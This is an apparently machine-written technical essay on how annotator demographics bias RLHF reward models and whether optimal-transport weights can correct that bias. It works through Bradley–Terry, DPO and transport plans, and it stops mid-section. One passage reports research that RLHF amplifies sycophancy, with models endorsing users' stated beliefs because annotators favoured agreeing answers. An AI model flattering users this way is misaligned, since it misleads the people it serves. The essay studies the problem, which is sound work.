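# Reweighting annotators with optimal transport: can it correct bias in human feedback for reward models?

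## How do the people who label responses shape a reward model?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements of the models' output. People compare responses and pick the ones they prefer. Developers fit a second model, the reward model, to those choices, then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. The people who compare responses, called the annotator pool, are mostly paid contractors and crowdworkers, and they rarely resemble the population that the finished system serves. One remedy is to keep their labels but give some people's labels more weight, so that the weighted pool matches a target population. Optimal transport, the mathematics of finding the most efficient way to turn one distribution into another, can be used to compute these weights. Whether any weighting can help depends on how a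 person's choice becomes a score.

### From a choice to a score

A preference label records one person's choice between two responses to the same prompt. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in their survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, take an example from PRISM, a public dataset of such choices. Asked who the South African president is, one model answered "Jacob Zuma", while another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a current source. The annotator preferred the second answer.

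Developers collect these labels in different ways. For OpenAI's InstructGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, chosen with a screening test, and had them rank four to nine responses per prompt (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs, each of which serves as a label. Anthropic's researchers had crowdworkers chat with a model and choose the more helpful and honest of two responses at each turn, largely leaving it to the workers' intuition what "helpful" meant (*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2022). Ordinary users may supply labels too. Lodoen and Orchard reproduce a ChatGPT screen that asks the user to pick between two answers, and they presume that the choice goes into a later reward model (*Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement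 Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025).

To turn choices into numbers, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model. Each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a score $r(x,y)$, and the probability that a person prefers one response to another is the logistic function of the difference in scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

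Two responses with equal scores are equally likely to win the comparison. A response that leads by 1 has a 73% chance of winning, and one that leads by 2 has an 88% chance. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change these chances.

The reward model is typically a language model with its last layer swapped for one that outputs a single number. Given $n$ labels, where $y_w$ is the response the annotator preferred and $y_l$ the one the annotator rejected, developers adjust its parameters $\theta$ to minimise

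$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x_k, y_{w,k}) - r_\theta(x_k, y_{l,k})\big)$$

The loss on a label is small when the reward model already scores the preferred response higher than the other (0.13 if it is 2 points higher) and large when it scores it lower (2.13 if it is 2 points lower).

Suppose many annotators compare the same two responses and a fraction $p$ of them prefer the first. Let $\Delta$ be the reward model's score for the first response minus its score for the second. The average loss on that pair is $-p\log\sigma(\Delta) - (1-p)\log(1-\sigma(\Delta))$. Its derivative is $\sigma(\Delta) - p$, so the loss is lowest when $\sigma(\Delta) = p$, or $\Delta = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$. A 70% majority gives a gap of 0.85. A sufficiently flexible reward model therefore learns what share of its annotators prefer each response, expressed as a score gap. Ouyang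 and colleagues had only one contractor label most comparisons, to save money, so the reward model has to infer the split on any one pair from labels on similar pairs.

The scores then steer the language model. Developers look for the policy $\pi$ (the language model viewed as a distribution over responses) that maximises the average score minus a penalty, of strength $\beta$, for drifting from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Without the penalty, the policy can wander off to odd responses that happen to score well. The best policy has a known form, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write as

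$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

A score gap of $\Delta$ between two responses therefore multiplies the odds of producing the first over the second by $e^{\Delta/\beta}$. If $\beta = 0.1$, the 70–30 split above multiplies those odds by about 4,800. The model then almost always favours the response that a moderate majority of annotators preferred, so it matters a great deal who makes up that majority.

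Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, rearranges the same formula. It replaces the score in the Bradley–Terry loss with $\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$ and trains the language model directly on the labels, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. DPO still averages over the same labels, so the problem of who supplied them remains.

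### How much one annotator counts

The factor $1/n$ in the loss gives every label equal weight, and no term records who gave a label. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook that shares its title with the survey, implements the loss in one line of code that ends in an unweighted mean. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists among the Bradley–Terry assumptions that preferences are independent across pairs, with "no annotator effects", and adds that practice often violates these assumptions.

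Equal weight per label is not equal weight per person. Let annotator $i$ give $N_i$ labels, with an average loss of $L_i(\theta)$ over them. Sorting the sum by person gives

$$L(\theta) = \sum_i \frac{N_i}{n}\, L_i(\theta)$$

Someone who labels 1,000 comparisons counts ten times as much as someone who labels 100. A group counts in proportion to its share of the labels, whatever its share of the people. Anthropic's researchers found that roughly 20 crowdworkers produced about 80% of their data, and they treated all comparisons as "of equal weight".

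Ouyang and colleagues departed from the plain mean in one respect. Pairs from a single ranking task are highly correlated, and the reward model overfitted when the researchers shuffled all the pairs together, so they averaged the pairs from each task into one training item. A task with nine responses then counted no more than a task with four, but a contractor who ranked more prompts still had more influence. In the same paper, they suggest that when text disproportionately affects a minority group, the labels of annotators from that group might deserve more weight.

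Writing such weights into the loss is easy. Give annotator $i$ a weight $w_i$ and divide by the number of labels that person supplied:

$$L_w(\theta) = \frac{1}{\sum_i w_i}\sum_i w_i\,\frac{1}{N_i}\sum_{k \in \text{labels of } i} \ell_k(\theta)$$

Here $\ell_k$ is the loss on a single label. Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, use a loss of this form with DPO. They describe the division by $N_i$ as "one person, one voice" and use $w_i$ to make the pool representative. Their weights come from the kind of lottery used to select citizens' assemblies, but the formula works with weights from any source, including a transport plan. They also divide by the sum of the weights in each training batch, so doubling every weight doesn't change the size of the training steps.

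Setting every $w_i$ to 1 gives each person equal influence, while setting $w_i = N_i$ gives the usual loss. A developer who uses the usual loss without thinking about weights is therefore weighting people by how many labels they gave, which seems hard to defend as a principle of representation. But if one person gave five labels and another gave 500, equal influence makes each of the five count a hundred times as much as each of the 500, even if it is a mistake.

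### Three faults that share a name

Researchers use "annotator bias" for at least three different faults, and reweighting people addresses only one of them.

Composition bias arises because the pool contains different kinds of people from the target population, or the same kinds in different proportions. The combined labels can then misrepresent that population even if each one is careful and sincere. The InstructGPT contractors were mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia, and OpenAI acknowledges in *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) that their preferences and the researchers' own are not guaranteed to match those of any broader group. As a check, Ouyang and colleagues split their labelers into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested them on the fifth. Accuracy was 72.4% for labelers whose data the models had seen and 69.6%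 for the rest. The small drop suggests that individual labelers' quirks had little effect, but it is much weaker evidence about composition bias, because the fifth group came from the same narrow pool as the other four.

Some labels are careless or mistaken. Anthropic's crowdworkers often preferred responses with dead web links, which they could have caught with one click, and their choices agreed with the researchers' only about 63% of the time. Other labels may not reflect any preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, borrow the term "non-attitude" from survey research for an answer that a person gives merely to complete the task. Using the PRISM and PluriHarms datasets, they found that dropping the most inconsistent annotators flipped the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points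 on a 100-point scale.

Weighting annotators by their traits cannot correct for careless labeling. If an annotator picks between two responses at random a fraction $e$ of the time, a true preference rate of $p$ appears as $(1-e)p + e/2$, which is closer to 1/2. Giving that annotator more weight increases the effect of this distortion. Reweighting can therefore make the bias worse when the few annotators from an under-represented group are careless.

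Annotators also have flaws that nearly all of them share, such as a preference for long answers. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reports that annotators in several separate collection efforts tended to pick the longer response. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) calls the effect consistent but modest. *Cheems* (2025), a study of Chinese-language reward models, found that people favoured the longer answer when the difference in length was moderate and the shorter one when it was very large. Current reward models do not necessarily reproduce this preference. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that an older reward model rewarded wordiness, while state-of-the-art ones can overcorrect and penalise it.

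Flattery may be the more serious case. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) cites an analysis of existing labels in which responses that matched a user's views were more likely to be preferred. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) show that, to a first approximation, optimisation makes the language model endorse users' stated beliefs more often if responses that endorse those beliefs score higher on average than responses that do not. They found that such score gaps were common in their computational experiments.

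Reweighting groups of annotators cannot remove a flaw that is the same in every group. Suppose the flaw adds $b$ to the rate at which each group prefers the longer or more flattering response. Weights that sum to one average these rates, so the weighted rate is also raised by $b$. If the flaw is stronger in some groups than in others, reweighting will change its size, but the weights aren't chosen to reduce it, so it may grow.

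Survey statisticians make much the same distinction. The paper on *balance* (2023), a software package for weighting survey samples, divides total survey error into representation error, which concerns who answers, and measurement error, which concerns how well the answers reflect what the survey is meant to measure. A larger sample fixes neither, and the package addresses only representation error.

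*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) splits labelling error into the difficulty of the item, an annotator's stable tendencies and momentary lapses. A stable tendency might be ignorance of medicine or a political outlook. If the question has one right answer, both are errors, and the sensible response is to find better annotators. If the question is one of values, the label should record the outlook, and it makes sense to ask how many people in the population share it. Reweighting by population share suits questions of value, but on a factual question, such as one about vitamin D, it would only reproduce the population's misconceptions in proportion to how common they are.

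### The gap that weights should close

Composition bias fits in one formula. Take a comparison $c$ between two responses, and let $m_c(z)$ be the fraction of people with traits $z$ (age, country, political views or whatever the developer has recorded) who prefer the first. Let $s(z)$ be the share of labels that come from people with those traits, and $t(z)$ their share of the target population. The label frequency in the pool, the frequency in the target population and the gap between them are

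$$p_{\text{pool}} = \sum_z s(z)\,m_c(z), \qquad p_{\text{target}} = \sum_z t(z)\,m_c(z), \qquad p_{\text{target}} - p_{\text{pool}} = \sum_z \big[t(z) - s(z)\big]\,m_c(z)$$

The formula assumes that annotators choose as other people with the same traits would. The gap is zero if the shares match or if the traits don't affect the choice, so even a badly skewed pool creates no gap on questions where everyone agrees.

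Suppose that people under 40 make up 40% of a population but supply 80% of the labels, and that 70% of them prefer response A to response B, compared with 30% of older people. Then 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 62% of the labels favor A, although only 46% of the population prefers it. A reward model fitted to the raw labels gives A a reward 0.49 higher than B's, when it should be 0.16 lower. With $\beta = 0.1$ as before, the language model's odds of giving A over B rise about 130-fold, when they should fall to a fifth of their original value.

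Weighting each label by $t(z)/s(z)$, which is 0.5 for the younger group and 3 for the older, closes the gap exactly. The weights are easy to compute for two groups, but with a dozen traits, most combinations that occur in the population will have one annotator or none. The ratio is then unreliable, or undefined because $s(z)$ is zero.

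## How much do annotators' backgrounds and attitudes change what is learned?

Weighting annotators by a dozen traits is worthwhile only if those traits affect what people prefer. Annotators are plausibly an unusual group, although developers publish little that would let outsiders check. It is less clear how much their choices differ from everyone else's. Reward models match the views of some groups better than those of others, yet knowing people's age, religion and education barely helps to predict which response they will pick.

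### Who does the labelling

Li, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally*, suggest that labelling has concentrated in certain regions because workers there speak good English and wages are low. For *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, TechEquity and AWU-CWA, a union of Alphabet workers, surveyed 160 data workers in the United States between April and July 2025. Among those who answered the questions on gender and race, 52% were women and 39% men, and 80% were White, 10% Hispanic or Latino, 9% Asian or Pacific Islander and 8% Black. The Hispanic share is about half that of the US population. A third of respondents reported a disability, a quarter relied on public assistance, and the median wage was $15 an hour. A pool like this could match the census on gender and still differ from the general population in health and income.

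These percentages are only a rough guide to any one developer's pool. The organisers recruited through social media and worker networks, and the respondents included content moderators and search raters as well as people who judge chatbot responses. They worked for 28 different vendors and had been in the job for a median of one year. A developer who buys labels through such vendors may not know the annotators' traits, which are needed for matching.

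### A dataset that records who is judging

Researchers who want to link preferences to traits often use PRISM, the public dataset that supplied the South African president example. *PRISM-X* (2026) reports that it has 1,500 participants across 75 countries. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, add that the participants were crowdworkers, took part in late 2023, and included census-representative samples for the United States and the United Kingdom. The 1,396 people in their analysis were born in 75 countries but lived in only 35.

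Participants first filled in a survey that recorded their age, gender, education, employment, marital status, English proficiency, religion, ethnicity and location, but not their political affiliation. They also described their values, wrote a few sentences on how an AI should behave, and rated the importance of qualities such as factuality, safety and creativity.

Participants then held up to seven conversations, some on any topic, some about their values and some about a controversial subject. They wrote the opening prompt, and up to four of 21 language models answered it. They rated each answer on a sliding scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which was recorded as a score from 1 to 100 that they could not see. They then continued the conversation with the model they had rated highest. Pairing the answers to the same prompt turns these ratings into preference labels.

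When people write their own prompts, the data is more realistic but harder to interpret, because two groups' ratings can differ because of what they asked as well as how they judged. For example, Chen and colleagues found that people favored longer answers more strongly in conversations about controversial topics. A group that raised more of these topics would appear to like long answers more, even if its members judged the same way as everyone else. Writing their own prompts also means that few people judge the same pair of responses, so researchers can't simply count how each group voted on a given pair.

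### Whose views do reward models match?

Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, compared reward models with opinion surveys. Elle gave seven open-source reward models, released around 2023, a survey question together with each of its possible answers, and recorded the score for each answer. A softmax (exponentiating the scores and dividing by their sum) turned the scores into a distribution over answers, which Elle could compare with the distribution of answers from a group of people. For questions with ordered answers, the measure of alignment over a set of questions $Q$ was

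$$A = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q}\left(1 - \frac{W\big(D_{\text{model}}(q),\, D_{\text{group}}(q)\big)}{N_q - 1}\right)$$

Here $N_q$ is the number of possible answers and $W$ is the Wasserstein distance. This distance is the least total movement of probability, counted in steps along the scale, that turns one distribution into the other. For example, if a question has four answers and moving 30% of the probability by one step would make the two distributions match, the distance is 0.3 and the alignment on that question is 1 − 0.3/3 = 0.9.

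Elle used 493 questions from Pew Research surveys of Americans, with answers broken down into 60 groups, along with PRISM. On average, the reward models best matched people from the American South with less formal education. They also matched people with incomes below $30,000 well, but matched some religious groups and people with more extreme political views poorly. The ranking of groups was fairly consistent across reward models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. The rankings of income groups (0.91) and political parties (0.83) were the most consistent, while the ranking of ethnic groups was much less so (0.30). On PRISM, the correlations were lower, between 0.08 and 0.66 depending on the trait.

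The consistent order of groups does not imply large gaps between them, and the choice of reward model affected alignment more than the choice of group did. Overall alignment with PRISM respondents, which Elle measured with a different distance, ranged from 0.73 for one reward model to 0.93 for another. The ranking can't be attributed to annotators either, because Starling, one of the seven reward models, showed much the same order even though its developers trained it on comparisons made by an AI model. Some of the pattern probably comes from the underlying language models, in which case reweighting annotators would not remove that part. Prompting didn't remove the pattern either. Elle tried three ways of telling the reward models which group to answer for, but most models matched the groups better without the instruction.

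Li and colleagues used people's ratings of actual responses instead of survey answers. They tested nine reward models on PRISM and counted how often each model ranked two responses in the same order as the participant. For each trait, they then calculated the difference between the highest and lowest group agreement rates.

| Trait | Average gap over nine models (points) | Range | Models with a significant difference (p < 0.05) |
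|---|---|---|---|
| Religion | 11.6 | 7.8–16.1 | 8 |
| English proficiency | 7.7 | 4.2–11.1 | 4 |
| Location | 5.9 | 2.7–8.1 | 8 |
| Ethnicity | 5.8 | 3.5–8.4 | 9 |
| Education | 4.4 | 2.5–6.0 | 2 |
| Age | 3.7 | 1.0–5.4 | 8 |
| Employment | 3.7 | 1.3–5.3 | 8 |
| Marital status | 3.6 | 2.0–7.3 | 7 |
| Gender | 2.5 | 0.8–5.6 | 4 |

These gaps probably overstate the real differences. The gap between the best and worst groups grows with the number of groups, and small groups produce extreme values by chance. If a model agrees with people about two-thirds of the time, the rate for a group with 200 comparisons has a standard error of more than 3 percentage points, even before accounting for each person having supplied several comparisons. English proficiency has the second-largest gap but a significant difference in only four models, as one would expect if the extremes came from small groups.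 Participants also wrote their own prompts, so a model may agree less with one group because that group asked harder questions.

Still, some of the difference seems to come from the training data. The gap between locations is 8.1 points for RM-Mistral-7B and 5.1 for Eurus-RM-7B, although both start from the same base model. Li and colleagues attribute this to the different preference datasets. That makes it plausible that annotators' traits matter, but datasets also differ in their prompts, responses and labelling instructions.

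In a much larger collection of preferences, model rankings varied more by age than by politics or ethnicity. For *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) had 23,404 people in the United States and the United Kingdom chat with two anonymous models at once and pick the better one. They ranked 28 models overall and within each age, political and ethnic group. A model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium, for example, ranked first among Americans aged 18–34 but fifth among those over 55. In the United Kingdom, it ranked second in the younger group and tenth in the older one.

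Ranks exaggerate differences between models with similar scores, and many of the lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable. The three researchers work for Prolific, a company that recruits study participants, so they have an interest in showing that recruitment matters. But a developer whose annotators are young should worry more about their result than about the PRISM figures, because the participants judged recent models and the sample was over fifteen times as large as PRISM's.

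### How little a trait says about one person

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, split each person's label into parts. For a text $x$ and a person with traits $z$, the label is

$$y = c(x) + \delta(x, z) + \varepsilon$$

where $c(x)$ is the average judgement of the text, $\delta(x,z)$ is the shift that goes with the person's traits, and $\varepsilon$ is whatever those traits leave unexplained. In three datasets where many people judged whether the same texts were offensive, no single trait accounted for more than 6.2% of the variation among people judging the same text. In two of the datasets, the maximum was 1.7% and 2.6%. Pairs of annotators agreed 63–71% of the time, and belonging to the same group raised that by at most 3.1 points.

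*Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms*, a 2025 paper, cites an analysis of eight datasets in which age, gender, location, income, politics and education together explained only a limited part of the variation between annotators.

Preference labels seem to behave the same way. Chen and colleagues trained a model on PRISM participants' pooled ratings, and it correctly predicted how other participants would order two responses 65.8% of the time. Adding demographics and experience with language models lowered accuracy by 0.55 points, presumably because the model fitted chance patterns. The most useful kind of personal information raised accuracy by 0.13 points, while a better pooled model with no personal information raised it by 1.11.

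People still differ in how an answer's length affects their ratings. Chen and colleagues estimated an average effect of 0.23, in standardised units, with a standard deviation of 0.17 between people. If those effects follow a normal distribution, roughly one person in eleven marks longer answers down, though demographics are not a good guide to which people do.

Attitudes look more promising than demographic traits, provided they concern the task. *Beyond Demographics* (2025) reports that demographic traits had less influence on people's judgements of texts, and cites work in which attitudes directly related to the task mattered more. In *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), annotators labelled social media posts about US elections. The strongest association was between political ideology and the label "speculation", with a Cramér's V (a measure of association from 0 to 1) of 0.27. For education,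 the highest value was 0.13. Squaring these values gives about 7% of the variation in the label for ideology and under 2% for education.

Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, analysed four datasets of harmful language and also found a strong role for attitudes, although the effects varied considerably between datasets. In the two datasets they analysed in full, no annotator characteristic had a reliable effect on its own, but some mattered in combination with the text. In one dataset, for example, hateful words changed older annotators' ratings more than younger annotators', a difference that an average over all texts would hide.

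In PRISM, participants' ratings of how much they cared about general values such as factuality and safety did not detectably improve Chen and colleagues' predictions. Requests for shorter or longer answers were more informative. People who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ones. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (2025) has a language model describe each person's values. These descriptions predicted judgements better than demographics did in four of the five datasets that recorded both. However, a trait is useful for weighting only if someone knows how common it is in the target population, and national statistics offices collect data on age but not on preferred answer length.

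### Why a small share can still matter

It would be easy to conclude from the 6.2% that the makeup of the pool hardly matters. That would be a mistake, because a share of variance is a squared quantity and hides the size of the underlying difference. Take two equally large groups whose rates of preferring response A differ by $g$, and let $p$ be the overall rate. The share of variance that group membership explains is

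$$R^2 = \frac{g^2}{4p(1-p)}$$

On an evenly divided prompt, $p = 0.5$ and the share of variation explained is $g^2$. A trait that explains 6.2% of the variation therefore corresponds to a gap of 25 percentage points, such as 62.5% in one group and 37.5% in the other, and 1.7% corresponds to 13 points. Small differences in agreement can also correspond to large gaps. With two equal groups, the extra agreement between members of the same group is also $g^2$, so an increase of 3.1 points implies that the groups' rates differ by about 18 points.

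Suppose the first group makes up half the population but supplies 80% of the labels. The population is split evenly between A and B, but 57.5% of the labels favour A, so the reward model learns a score gap of 0.30 where there should be none. With $\beta = 0.1$, as in the earlier examples, the language model's odds of giving A rather than B rise to about 20 times their starting value. For a trait that explains 1.7% of the variation, they still rise to almost 5 times their starting value.

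Collecting more labels from the same pool doesn't remove the bias. Individual quirks average out as the number of labels grows, but the difference between groups stays. In this example, chance variation in the share of votes for A is as large as the bias at about 45 labels. With more labels the bias is larger, and a reward model that learns from thousands of similar comparisons is far past that point. Wang and colleagues saw the same effect when they trained language models to predict offensiveness labels. Giving the models demographic information did not consistently improve predictions of individual labels. But when the researchers averaged the predictions for each text, the squared error fell from 0.120 to 0.075 if the models also reasoned about how the demographic traits might matter.

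Annotators' backgrounds bias labels mostly on contested prompts. In *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025), differences between tweets accounted for 92% of the variance in judgements of sexism, leaving at most 8% for the annotators' traits. Yet the odds that a Black annotator called a tweet sexist were 5.5 times those of a White annotator. If half of White annotators consider a tweet sexist, that ratio implies that 85% of Black annotators do. If 99% of White annotators consider it sexist, the figure for Black annotators is 99.8%, so the label hardly depends on which group the annotator belongs to.

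Judging offensiveness or sexism is a different task from choosing between two chatbot answers, and 6.2% is the highest figure for any trait in three datasets. The groups may well agree on requests to fix a spreadsheet. A developer doesn't need to know in advance which prompts divide people, because the same weights leave the expected result unchanged where the groups choose alike.

### Labels without a settled preference

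All of this assumes that annotators' labels reflect stable preferences. To check this, Ghafouri and colleagues used a language model to find similar prompts, looking for cases where one person had rated nearly the same thing twice. They called two ratings inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points on the 100-point scale. By this measure, 136 of 683 pairs (20%) were inconsistent in PRISM, and 240 of 673 (36%) in PluriHarms, a dataset of ratings of how harmful prompts are.

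Ghafouri and colleagues classified by hand the 44 inconsistent PRISM pairs in which the prompt, response and model were identical. They judged that 25 showed no real preference. One annotator gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another 14 looked like preferences that people had made up on the spot. One person gave a neutral answer to whether Kanye is a good role model 87 and then 54, and may have seen it as balanced the first time and evasive the second. In PluriHarms, 17% of ratings differed by more than 30 points between differently worded prompts that meant the same thing. One annotator gave a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems a harm score of 100 in one wording and 0 in another.

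These figures do not mean that a fifth of preference labels are worthless, because a reward model learns from comparisons. Someone who scores every answer 20 points lower on a bad day still ranks them in the same order. Within a PRISM conversation, the best and worst answers typically differed by 52 points, so a shift of 15 would often leave the choice unchanged. The researchers also selected the 44 cases for being inconsistent, so the proportion without a real preference cannot be generalized to other labels.

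Ghafouri and colleagues also found that more consistent annotators rated prompts as more harmful, with a correlation of −0.65 between inconsistency and average harm rating. They interpret this to mean that unstable labels are biased towards leniency. Part of the correlation may be an artefact of the scale, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

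The most important finding for weighting is that demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained little or none of the inconsistency. Giving more weight to an under-represented group should therefore not usually mean giving more weight to unstable labels. But it also means that weights based on those traits cannot filter out unstable labels, just as they cannot filter out careless ones. Asking the same people again, or dropping those who contradict themselves, might help.

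## What does optimal transport do to a pool of annotators?

Optimal transport handles empty cells by matching on similar traits when identical ones are missing. If the population includes retired farmers without a degree and the pool has none, their share of the influence can go to the annotators who resemble them most. Whether this changes what a reward model learns depends on how the annotators' total weights are set. If they are an input to the calculation, the average label doesn't change. Transport can correct composition bias only when the calculation itself produces those weights.

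### The transport problem

In 1781 Gaspard Monge asked how to move material from one set of places to another at the least total cost. He required everything at one place to go to a single destination, but Leonid Kantorovich's 1942 version allows it to be split among several. *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* (Peyré, 2025) explains Kantorovich's version for finite lists, which is all we need for a pool of annotators.

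Take $n$ annotators, where annotator $i$ starts with weight $a_i$, and divide the target population into $m$ cells, where cell $j$ is one kind of person with population share $b_j$. Both sets of numbers sum to 1. The transport cost $C_{ij}$ is a chosen distance between the traits of annotator $i$ and those of cell $j$. A transport plan is a table of non-negative numbers $P_{ij}$, the weight that moves from annotator $i$ to cell $j$. The cheapest plan solves

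$$\min_{P \ge 0}\ \sum_{i,j} C_{ij}P_{ij} \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_j P_{ij} = a_i, \qquad \sum_i P_{ij} = b_j$$

The row constraints require the plan to assign all of each annotator's weight, and the column constraints require each cell to receive its population share. The plan $P_{ij} = a_i b_j$ always satisfies both. It spreads each annotator's weight over all the cells in proportion to their shares, but it ignores the costs, so its total cost is usually high.

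The optimal transport problem doesn't involve labels, so a developer can compute a plan from the traits alone, before anyone has judged a response, and use it for every prompt.

### Eight annotators from one group and two from another

Suppose a pool has eight annotators from group A and two from group B, while the population is half A and half B. Moving weight within a group costs 0 and moving it across groups costs 1. On some comparison, A annotators prefer response 1 in 70% of their labels and B annotators in 30%. These shares and rates match the earlier example with younger and older annotators, so the pool's average is again 0.62 and a reward model fitted to the raw labels again gives response 1 a lead of 0.49. The population's average is 0.50, so the lead should be 0.

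A fixed-margin plan sets each annotator's total weight in advance. If every annotator has a weight of 0.1, group A has a total of 0.8, but target A can receive only 0.5. The plan has to send the remaining 0.3 to target B.

| | To target A | To target B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A annotators | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Group B annotators | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Total | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The total cost is 0.3. This is a Wasserstein distance between the pool's make-up and the population's. Elle applied the same kind of measure to survey answers.

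The table doesn't determine which A annotators move to target B. Five could go entirely to target A and three to target B, or each could split their weight five to three, at the same transport cost. Peyré proves that some optimal plan always has at most $n + m - 1$ non-zero entries, or 11 of the 20 here. With 1,000 annotators and 200 cells, at most 1,199 of the 200,000 entries need to be non-zero, so the typical annotator in such a plan contributes to only one or two cells.

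### Why a fixed-margin plan leaves the average alone

One tempting use of the plan is to fill in labels for people nobody asked. Each target cell gets the average label of the annotators whose weight went to it:

$$\hat y_j = \frac{1}{b_j}\sum_i P_{ij}\,y_i$$

Target A draws only on A annotators, so its imputed rate is 0.70. Target B's imputed rate is (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3)/0.5 = 0.54. Averaging the two cells by population share gives 0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.54 = 0.62, the same biased figure as before.

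This is no accident of the numbers. For any costs, traits and labels,

$$\sum_j b_j \hat y_j = \sum_j\sum_i P_{ij}\,y_i = \sum_i y_i \sum_j P_{ij} = \sum_i a_i y_i$$

The last step uses only the row constraint. The plan moves the bias without removing any of it. In the example, the imputed rate is exactly right for target A and 0.24 too high for target B. B is half the population, so its error accounts for the whole gap of 0.12.

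Training a reward model on the imputed labels doesn't help either. The Bradley–Terry loss on a comparison is linear in the labels, so if the model gives each response one score, the loss depends only on the labels' weighted average, and the model learns the same lead of 0.49. A model that also received the person's group as an input would do worse for group B. It would learn that a majority of group B, 54%, prefer response 1, when only 30% do.

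Researchers in three fields have found this result. Dunipace (2021), in *Optimal Transport Weights for Causal Inference*, proves it for medical studies, where the missing labels are the outcomes patients would have had under another treatment. Jauslin and Tillé (2021), in *An Efficient Approach for Statistical Matching of Survey Data*, merge two surveys whose respondents answered different questions and find that the mean of the imputed answers equals the donors' weighted mean. Burman, Gamalo and colleagues (2026), in *Transporting Randomized Trial Effects to Real-World Populations via Riesz-Calibrated Optimal Transport*, aim to apply drug trial results to ordinary patients and observe that transport with both margins fixed "yields the constant weight one".

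Fixed-margin plans can also be used to combine surveys. Jauslin and Tillé use one to estimate tables that cross a question from one survey with a question from another, which neither survey could supply alone. But they first adjust both sets of survey weights so that the totals of the shared traits agree, and any correction to the averages comes from that adjustment. A developer who runs transport on equally weighted annotators has skipped that step.

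### Letting the annotators' weights vary

A free-source plan drops the row constraint. The cells keep their population shares, but an annotator's total weight can be anything, and the row sums of the plan become the new weights:

$$\min_{P \ge 0}\ \sum_{i,j} C_{ij}P_{ij} \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i P_{ij} = b_j, \qquad\text{then}\quad w_i = \sum_j P_{ij}$$

This problem is much easier because there is no limit on the weight an annotator can receive, so each cell can be solved separately by assigning all its weight to the nearest annotator. *On the Convergence of Semi-Relaxed Sinkhorn* (Fukunaga and Kasai, 2022) notes that the answer is a sum of minimum costs and takes less computation than a full linear program.

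In the example, target A's weight of 0.5 goes to the eight A annotators and target B's 0.5 goes to the two B annotators. If ties are split equally, each A annotator gets 0.0625 and each B annotator gets 0.25. These are 0.625 and 2.5 times the original weight of 0.1, and those factors are the ratios of population share to pool share. The weights are therefore the same as under post-stratification, and the weighted average is 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.50.

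Splitting target B's weight equally between the two B annotators is an extra rule. Giving all of it to one of them would also have zero transport cost, and half of the estimate would then depend on one person's choices.

With finer traits, some cells may have no annotators. Post-stratification cannot fill an empty cell, whereas a free-source plan always matches the people in it to the nearest annotator, however distant. Dunipace points out that this is nearest-neighbour matching with replacement, in which one annotator can stand in for many people. The method is quick to compute and easy to explain, but it can converge slowly unless the cost function is a distance raised to a power greater than half the number of traits. Squared distance meets this condition only for three traits or fewer.

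Fukunaga and Kasai also study a compromise that lets the annotators' weights change but penalizes the change. The penalty is $\tau$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new weights and the old, which measures how far apart the two distributions are. In the example, the penalty makes no difference while $\tau$ is below about 0.72, because moving weight across groups adds more to the objective than changing the weights does. Above that, the correction weakens. At $\tau = 2$, group B's total weight is 0.29 and the estimate is 0.58. As $\tau$ grows without limit, the solution approaches the fixed-margin plan.

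### Entropic regularisation

A rule that gives each cell's whole weight to the nearest person is fragile. If one annotator in a pool of 1,000 happens to be nearest to 5% of the population, that person ends up with at least 50 times an equal share, and their quirks count 50-fold too. Entropic regularisation spreads the weight out by adding a term to the cost:

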